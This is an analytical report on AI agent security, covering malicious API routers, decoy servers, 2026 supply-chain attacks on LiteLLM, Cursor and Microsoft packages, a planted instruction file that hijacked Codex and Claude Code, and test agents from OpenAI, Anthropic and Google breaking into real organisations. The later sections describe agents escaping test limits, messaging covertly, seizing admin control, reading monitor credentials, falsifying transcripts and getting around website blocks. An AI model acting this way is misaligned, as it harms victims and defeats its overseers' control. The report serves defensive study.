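### What the counts leave out

Nine of the 428 routers tested altered tool calls. If these confirmed cases were genuine, nine is a lower bound on the number that do so, because some routers may misbehave only under conditions the tests did not meet.

The 17 is a lower bound on the number of routers that exposed a key, because it leaves out any key that a thief copied but did not use. If half of the thieves used the keys they copied, about 34 routers exposed one. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the survey's total can't be corrected. There could still be fewer than 17 thieves, because routers often forward requests to other routers, and one thief at a shared supplier could account for several cases. Users of each affected router would still have been exposed.

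These rates can't be projected to company gateways. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from two open-source templates. The survey excluded enterprise and invitation-only services. A company that runs its own gateway doesn't have to trust an anonymous reseller, but it is still exposed to flaws in the gateway software. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw, disclosed by LiteLLM's developers in August 2026, that let any authenticated user make the gateway send its provider keys to a destination of the user's choice. The router survey didn't measure how often attackers exploit such flaws.

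The choice of sample matters even among resold services. Wu and colleagues chose 20 services with English interfaces, public prices and payment by credit card or PayPal, and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. They sent separate, harmless requests and did not execute the tool calls that came back. If the responses were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of injected content in such responses is about 0.09% by the 3/n rule.

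But the responses came from only 20 services. If 2% of routers altered tool calls, a random sample of 20 would include no such routers about two-thirds of the time. The two studies are therefore compatible. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the differences between the studies' tests.

A router's behaviour can also change after a survey. Wu and colleagues found four services returning disabled tool calls in their first round of tests, but none in a second round 11 to 18 days later.

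### A leaked key and weak decoy routers

An honest router can expose its users if it forwards their requests through a stolen key or an insecure supplier. Liu and colleagues ran two studies of this risk.

In the first, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. The key gave access to real models, unlike a canary credential. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens. The traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several other credentials.

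The provider's logs often couldn't show whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain of routers had used the key. The study therefore shows how much traffic one leaked key can expose, but not how many routers use leaked keys.

In the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with known vulnerabilities or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Help Net Security reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. The decoys later became part of working routes, and other people's coding agents began sending requests through them.

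| What passed through the decoys | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens | About 2 billion |
| Visible prompts and responses | About 13 GB |
| Codex sessions | 440 |
| Projects or machines | 398 |
| Different credentials | 99 |
| Sessions that ran tool calls without approval | 401 |

A malicious operator in the same position could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent program was set to run commands without anyone reviewing them first, so the attacker would have needed no special effort to avoid detection.

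That 91% comes from sessions that reached insecure routers, so it is a poor estimate for developers in general. People who use cheap resold access may be more willing to leave an agent unattended, and one heavy user could account for many sessions.

The developers had little chance of discovering the problem, because the operator of even a carefully chosen router might buy access from a second router that used one of the decoys.

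### The ethics of receiving other people's sessions

The developers behind the 440 sessions did not know their code and credentials were passing through a research project, so they could not consent. An AWS canary key avoids this problem because no one's real work depends on it.

According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers kept only aggregate metadata and salted hashes, and retired their own exposed credentials when the observation period ended. A salted hash is computed from the data and a random value, and researchers can use such hashes to count different credentials without storing them.

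These precautions reduce the harm from a later data leak, but the decoys still had to process the conversations in plain text. Discarding the credentials also has a drawback, because a hash alone doesn't reveal which key its owner needs to replace.

In the study's favor, it produced direct evidence of agent sessions passing through insecure routers that their users could not see, and some of those sessions might otherwise have gone through a thief's router. However, the researchers added more insecure routers to the market and supplied the model access that made them useful. They could have refused each session on arrival, which would have exposed less private data but made it harder to learn how the agents were configured.

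### Decoy MCP servers

A company can also place a decoy where only an intruder should find it. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes a fake MCP server. The defender adds its address to an agent's settings file, next to those of the real servers. An attacker who has broken into the developer's machine may read that file to find other systems to attack.

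The decoy offers fake tools with tempting names, including one for reading passwords from a company vault. Zeltser distinguishes two kinds of alert. A `tools/list` request shows that someone has viewed the available tools. A `tools/call` request is stronger evidence of intent, because the caller has chosen a tool and supplied arguments. Those arguments may reveal which password or database table the attacker wanted. The fake vault can also return an AWS canary key, which triggers another alert if the attacker uses it.

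The most obvious source of false alarms is the developer's own agent, which reads the same settings file and would connect to the decoy in every session. In Claude Code, the developer can prevent this by disabling the decoy server but leaving its entry in the file, where an intruder can still find the address.

Zeltser presents a working design but no field results, so the share of attacks it detects is unknown. In *Optional Traps* (2026), an attacking agent reached its target in two laboratory test sessions without touching a decoy in either. Two sessions are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that an intrusion can occur without triggering a decoy.

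### Scans of exposed services

Decoys on the public internet receive a lot of traffic that isn't aimed at their owners, because search engines such as Shodan and Censys continuously scan for reachable services and attackers use similar methods to find targets.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured this traffic with four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who can reach a server can use it. The decoys ran in a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

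| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Get information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Send a prompt or other input to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The researchers identified attacks by looking for harmful content in the requests, such as attempts to read stored credentials or install cryptocurrency-mining software. Most prompts were simple tests such as multiplication problems, which suggests that the senders were checking whether a real model would answer. Some requests offered the model tools for reading and writing files, so the senders may have wanted to run an agent on someone else's server.

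The total number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all traffic, while the median address sent two or three to each decoy it contacted. Even the requests to change models included many tests. Of the 3,832 requests to download a model, 2,232 used names that looked like probes.

Elzer and colleagues cite HIVE-AI, a decoy system that imitated five AI services and recorded 16,682 "attack requests" from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. That is about 830 requests a day, compared with about 870 a day for each of their own Ollama decoys. They describe most of their own traffic as automated discovery, so the two totals may reflect different definitions more than different levels of danger.

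The security company GreyNoise also used decoys to study activity between October 2025 and January 2026. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes two campaigns in GreyNoise's data. In one, the senders looked for reachable AI gateways and asked simple questions to identify their models. In the other, they tried to make AI applications contact outside addresses. Zenity Labs thinks attackers are more likely than researchers to be behind the second campaign, but the technique alone doesn't establish intent because security testers also use it to check for flaws.

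Some scans target agent software. In 2026, decoys at the SANS Internet Storm Center logged requests for the settings and credential files of Claude Code and OpenClaw. The senders evidently knew where these programs store secrets. But anyone can send the same request to thousands of addresses, so the requests do not show that the senders had chosen a particular victim.

The studies use different evidence to separate scanning from attacks.

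| Study | Evidence used | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Access attempts, followed by real agent sessions through the decoys | Who added the decoys to working routes, and why |
| Elzer and colleagues | The content of each request | Whether an address that only asked for information would attack later |
| GreyNoise, as described by Zenity Labs | Patterns across two campaigns | Whether the senders were attackers or security testers |
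| SANS Internet Storm Center | Requests for files that contain agent credentials | Whether the senders had a particular victim in mind |

Liu and colleagues interpreted the 40,000 access attempts they recorded as a mix of scanning and reuse by other routers, and did not claim that each was a targeted attack.

Internet scans can overstate how many real servers are exposed at any one time. Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan count of nearly 20,000 public Ollama servers and another project's total of 152,137 endpoints over 362 days. The larger figure is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online at different times and may count a server more than once if its address changed. Either count may also include decoys.

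None of these public decoys can show how often attackers target a particular company. An attacker interested in a bank has little reason to visit an anonymous server in a university network. The bank would learn more from a decoy in its own agents' settings, although it might wait years for an alert.

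## Incidents in which agent software was compromised

In four attacks in 2026, attackers altered software that developers already used, and developers received the altered versions through ordinary installs and updates. Two of the attacks hit LiteLLM, the open-source router. In the third, the maker of the code editor Cursor unknowingly distributed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension through the editor's marketplace. The fourth hit agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The LiteLLM and Microsoft packages reached users through PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The October release of LiteLLM was also available as Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program.

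| Case | What the attackers altered | Who noticed, and what revealed it | Time available | Reach | What remained at risk after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Two PyPI releases, with code to steal credentials and install a backdoor | A user whose machine crashed | About 3 hours (LiteLLM's figure is 40 minutes) | Installations unknown; stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | Stolen credentials; backdoors on infected machines |
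| LiteLLM, 21 October | One release on PyPI and as Docker images, with similar code | Security companies analysed the package; first alarm unknown | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes as Docker images | About 49,000 PyPI downloads | Stolen credentials, some of which the attacker tried within hours; a backdoor |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, 29 October | Two versions, with code to open remote access | A security company found extra code in the extension; what alerted Cursor is unknown | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | The attacker's login key, and scripts that survive uninstalling |
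| Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November | Two PyPI releases, with code to steal credentials | Security companies found the code in the package; accounts differ on who was first | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | About 150 downloads, estimated from average rates | Stolen credentials, and possibly new cloud access tokens |

### Who raised the alarm

A bug in the malware exposed the March attack. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after the package crashed inside his Cursor editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that the code had started new processes in an endless loop until the machine failed.

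The attackers then tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the project owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Proulx's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) found that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to suppress the disclosure. A user who checked the project's page might have thought the report was a mistake.

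*LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites four security companies' analyses of the October release but does not identify who first noticed the compromise.

Phorion, a macOS security company, found the altered Claude Code extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Phorion found it on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was affected and said the extension was in Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor confirmed the problem in its marketplace. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the company removed the extension after detecting it, but does not say how Cursor detected it.

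In the Microsoft case, Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) credits the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* credits a fourth, OpenSourceMalware. Several teams may have found the same code independently within minutes.

No published account of these four cases describes a victim's own agent monitoring detecting the attack first. McMahon was a victim, but he noticed a crash rather than a monitoring alert. Agent monitoring may still have worked somewhere, since a company could have blocked one of the packages without telling anyone.

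Sharma argued that a behaviour monitor should catch a coding extension within seconds if it plants keys for SSH, the standard tool for remote login. This is plausible, because coding extensions rarely need to add login keys and a host monitor can record changes to the key file. But the extension in this incident was available for about 11 hours, and none of the reports mentions such an alarm.

### How the attackers got in

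Early accounts of the March attack gave different causes. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM initially suspected that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead attributed the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. Attackers had altered Trivy five days earlier, and the altered scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. According to HackerNoon, the theft happened in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically.

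In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) confirm that the compromise came through Trivy, but they say the scanner ran in LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service. As LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, they are the better source on which service the company used. The evidence that the attackers controlled a maintainer's GitHub account dates from after the releases, when they used it to silence the warning, so it does not show how they published the packages.

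Trivy itself had been compromised because its developer, Aqua, did not cancel all its old credentials at once when it replaced them after an earlier attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it began signing its Docker images and allowed only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, to publish releases. The October attack succeeded anyway. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the cause:

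1. On 27 May, the project exposed the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public code repository. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker obtained similar tokens from two engineers.
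4. On 21 October, the attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported the next day that LiteLLM at first believed the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment. The analysis of 23 October replaced that explanation, and Jensen and Wang write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that they are confident of the sequence of events.

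According to the earlier account, LiteLLM had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in the body of a response in certain situations. A company that logs full responses at its router could therefore be storing working tokens, so the logs need the same protection as a password store.

The October case also shows that detection time depends on which event it is measured from. PyPI quarantined the release in under two hours, but by then the attacker had been able to use LiteLLM's systems for 11 days, and the master key had been public for almost five months.

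### How long and how widely the packages spread

The March packages were probably available for longer than the 40 minutes LiteLLM reports. The first package appeared at 10:39 UTC, so PyPI would have had to quarantine it at about 11:19. However, *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (Integrity360, 2026) dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Integrity360 and NHS Digital (2026) both put the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first package appeared. This fits the other events better, although the two organisations may have relied on the same source.

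The number of people who installed the March packages is unknown. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million monthly downloads, but that covers every version of LiteLLM. In August, the security company Hudson Rock provided better evidence when it analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. One company's stolen files can contain another company's credentials, so the number of domains is not a count of installations either.

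Wiz, a cloud security company, based the October figure of about 49,000 downloads on public PyPI data for the altered release. The number of affected organisations may be much smaller because of repeat downloads, but the figure excludes the Docker images.

TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimated about 150 downloads of Microsoft's package, based on the project's average of about 287 an hour. At that rate, there would have been about 148 downloads in the 31 minutes of the first release, and about 187 in total including the 8 minutes of the second.

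Both numbers assume that every download during those minutes fetched the newest version. The October LiteLLM release suggests this is too pessimistic. Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, which would be about 237,000 in the 104 minutes the release was on PyPI. Wiz's count is about a fifth of that, perhaps because many projects specify an older version. If the same fraction applied to agent-framework, the two releases would have had fewer than 40 downloads in total. The two projects have different users, so this is only a rough guide.

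Cursor's figure of 5,000 is a ceiling. The company has not said how many of those users loaded the altered extension.

### What removal left behind

Withdrawing a package from a registry prevents new installations, but copies already on users' machines keep running. The Cursor extension had installed separate scripts that stayed active after the user removed the extension. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines, run repair scripts and rebuild any system they could not confirm was clean.

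The damage was probably limited, because turning on remote login required administrator rights that the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines, and the attacker's hosting company took the server offline. The extension sent the attacker the names of stored credentials but not their values. A Mac that already had remote login turned on was still exposed until the server went down.

Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because the thief keeps them. About four and a half hours into the October attack, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Checking for that malware was risky because Python's package tool would start it again. LiteLLM told users to delete the files from the command line first and warned that a machine could be infected even if the listed files were missing.

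The code in agent-framework also asked cloud services to issue new access tokens. StepSecurity cautioned that it was unconfirmed whether any service did so. If one did, replacing the stored passwords would not cancel the new tokens, and a company would need to review which systems had permission to request them.

Microsoft also had to remove the attacker's access to its PyPI project. The second release appeared two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first, so the attacker could still publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026) reports that investigators suspected a stolen publishing account, but none of the reports establishes how the attacker got in. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the source code repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

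### What registry watchers could see

A developer who installed the altered agent-framework would have had little reason to suspect it. The name and publisher were genuine, and both releases loaded Microsoft's real core package, so the framework worked as usual while the added code collected credentials. That code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no agent was running. It made no tool calls and did not need a model, so monitoring only the agent's tool-call record would not have revealed it.

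A host monitor had a better chance of detecting the attack, because the malware read the settings of up to 300 other processes and then contacted an outside server. A network allowlist that omitted that server would have blocked the upload. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that he recommended such a list and credentials that expire within an hour.

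Security companies that watch a registry can also compare a new release with the previous one and with the project's public source code, an advantage over the scanners in the *MalTool* tests, which judged each tool by itself.

In March, Endor Labs found that the malicious code in LiteLLM's packages was missing from its GitHub repository, which had no matching release. StepSecurity found the same pattern in an earlier attack on another Microsoft package, the development kit for Azure Durable Functions. The attacker uploaded three versions in 35 minutes, and Microsoft's repository had no releases or build records for any of them.

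In October, an attacker made LiteLLM's official pipeline build from a different repository whose name differed by one hyphen, so the pipeline produced signed packages containing malicious code. Checking for a matching source release would not have been enough to detect this, because LiteLLM's own repository had a clean version numbered 1.107.0. Someone monitoring the packages could have found the attack by comparing their files with that source or by reading the build record, which named the wrong repository.

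Honest developers sometimes cause such mismatches by forgetting to label a release or generating extra files during a build, so a mismatch does not prove an attack. The attackers also tried to make their changes look routine. Even so, PyPI removed the second agent-framework release in about eight minutes, probably in part because people were already watching the project.

Users can benefit from this work by waiting to install new releases. A company that waited a day would have avoided all four attacks, because each altered version was gone within about 11 hours. However, the same wait would also delay security fixes by a day. Waiting also works only if someone can find the malware without being a victim of it. In March, the first alarm came from a user who had installed the package. If everyone had waited, the discovery would have depended on the registry watchers.

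A project whose lock file specified version 1.26.0 would have kept installing the clean package. IT-Administrator states that lock files would not have protected agent-framework users, but that is true only for projects that updated their lock files while an altered release was available.

### An instruction file on a customer's machine

In October 2026, a company's agent monitoring stopped an attack on a customer's machine. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security, which sells such monitoring, described the case in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates that report to 22 October.

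The company's software blocked a coding agent that was about to install a malicious npm package. When Weizman and Samet looked for the source of the instruction to install it, they found a text file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file resembled those developers use to guide coding agents. Nobody knew how it had got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

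The monitor detected the package because others had already identified it as malicious. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years before that. During those years, a monitor that relied on a list of known malicious packages would have allowed the installation. The monitoring's contribution was to link a routine block to a previously unknown planted file.

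Weizman and Samet then reproduced the attack. OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute for the malware. Claude Code was harder to fool, so they wrote a different file for it, with instructions to send its model requests to a server they controlled. Claude Code did so about half the time. This way they captured the user's login token, and they could also send back their own tool calls.

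The result is the same as if the developer had chosen a malicious router. An operator can look for this attack by checking the agent program's settings for unfamiliar addresses. Comparing tool calls with the user's request might also help, but the program sends the login token with its first request, before it receives any tool calls.

The published accounts do not give the number of attempts, so the precision of these rates is unknown. The number of people exposed is also unclear. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever Security's customers ran an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Those customers may not be typical, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

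### Compromises that nobody found

The table includes only attacks that defenders discovered, so its detection times can make detection look faster than it is. Suppose attackers compromise 100 agent packages in a year. Forty attacks are noisy, and defenders find them all within a day. The other 60 are quiet, and by the end of the year defenders have found only six, each after several months.

The public list then has 46 entries, and defenders found 87% of those attacks within a day. The true share among all 100 attacks is 40%, but readers cannot calculate it from the list because the other 54 attacks are missing.

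This bias is stronger for recent attacks. A list compiled in December 2026 can include an attack from November only if someone found it within a month. The npm campaign in the Forever Security case could not have appeared on any list during its first two years, even though it would have been the longest-running entry.

Without the crash, the packages might well have stayed available for longer than three hours. Trend Micro goes further in its account of the March attack, arguing that nobody would have noticed it if the malware had been better written. That claim is too strong, because others could still have found the mismatch between the packages and LiteLLM's public source code.

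Several security companies analysed LiteLLM and agent-framework within hours, but less popular software, such as an MCP server with a few dozen users, is unlikely to get the same attention. Agreement among those companies is limited evidence that they miss few attacks. They all examined the contents of published packages, so they could all miss an attack that leaves the package unchanged, such as one on a remote server that runs a tool's code.

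## How far defenders' knowledge lags behind attacks

Defenders found the altered packages of 2026 within hours of their release. Several intrusions by AI agents took much longer to come to light. In each case, the agent belonged to the company that had built it. The companies and the victims have published fairly exact dates, which show separately how long it took to notice an intrusion and how long it took to tell anyone about it.

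### Four dates

News reports often run together four dates that mean different things:

- **Attack:** the intruder gains access it should not have.
- **Discovery:** someone responsible for one of the systems involved recognises the intrusion. The victim and the agent's developer may do so at different times.
- **Attribution:** someone connects the intrusion with whoever is behind it.
- **Disclosure:** the party that knows about the intrusion tells the victim or the public.

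Only the time from attack to discovery measures how slow detection was. The time from discovery to disclosure depends on a company's decisions, and a better monitor would not shorten it. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Attack | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Victim: by 13 July | 20 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
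| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | Developer: by 12 August | By 12 August | Victim told: 10 September; public told: late September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | By September | By September | September |

In all four cases the developer was testing its model and did not intend the intrusion.

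### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore discovered the intrusion less than 58 hours after the first confirmed leak.

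Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze's summary of the company's timeline, nobody raised the signals' priority or combined them while the attack was developing. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source of the attack. The company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

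On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by agents inside the company's research systems. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role through this request.

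Attribution came nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim disclosed it, and it depended on comparing records from both companies. The alert that led to the attribution concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI lists no alert from its monitors for the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face.

Attribution can also change how people judge an attack. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the public could not tell whose model was responsible.

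### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen related behaviour well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

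The agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the first leak from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour to May.

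The June alarm reached the right people two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they linked it to the right test but mistakenly let the test continue. A more sensitive detector would not have fixed this.

Even after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the test runs continued until responders began shutting them down at 17:37. In those roughly five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

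Most of what the public knows about these alerts comes from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour but not the company's handling of it. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's account of its earlier alerts is still fairly credible, because it reflects badly on the company.

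The two reports differ on whether the agents' records were reliable. Wijk and colleagues judged that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately read. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. An investigator with only the transcripts would need a second source, such as host records, to check them.

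### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. These are better evidence of the government's response than later statements, because officials wrote them at the time.

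| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's public address for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the reported flaw is real | 88 |
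| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 93 |

The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the attack to the notification. Discovery took at most 55 of those days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to tell the agency.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had learned to notify victims even when it had only partial information. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's framework for publishing such cases puts those that affect other organisations on a slower track.

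The agency lost some time too. The email was in effect an alarm, but it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said was prone to hoaxes.

It is unclear whether the agency would ever have found the intrusion by itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the website blocked the agent several times before the agent got around the blocks. Those blocks could have warned the agency, but no published account mentions an alert there. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

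OpenAI also discovered the Medicare intrusion partly by chance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that the company found it during a review of past agent activity prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the intrusion might have gone undetected for longer.

### Anthropic and Google

Less is known about the timing of the other two cases. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates these tests back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest intrusion and its disclosure. These dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice the intrusion.

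At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. How much that statement shows depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had searched. OpenAI could have said the same in July, before it found the Medicare case.

The evidence for the Gemini case is weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news story about the Medicare portal, mentions in passing that Google's model gained access to three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Public confirmation came in September, three to five months later. The story calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but Anthropic's intrusions began in April.

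### From test agents to ordinary attackers

A developer can reread what its agents did, as OpenAI did to find the Medicare intrusion. Nobody would have sent the email about that intrusion if the intruder had been a criminal. The victim of a criminal has only its own records and perhaps those of its suppliers.

Hugging Face also had unusually good evidence. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, and skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes them as saying they reconstructed these from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. A more careful intruder might have deleted those logs. The count also leaves out any actions the investigators couldn't recover.

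On the other hand, an intruder that makes thousands of attempts in a few days gives a monitor more chances to detect it than a patient human would. The four cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long criminals go undetected, and the estimate could be too long or too short.

The incidents with public dates may not be typical of those involving developers' agents. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but most of the dates are not public. Its review of past activity covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. For a while, a review like this makes detection look slower than if the company had never looked, because every old case it finds adds a long delay to the record.

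### Growth in attack capability

Attackers' tools are improving quickly. One general measure of AI capability is METR's estimate of the longest task a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for this measure.

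The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the rates reflect how readily each model attacks without being asked as well as how capable it is.

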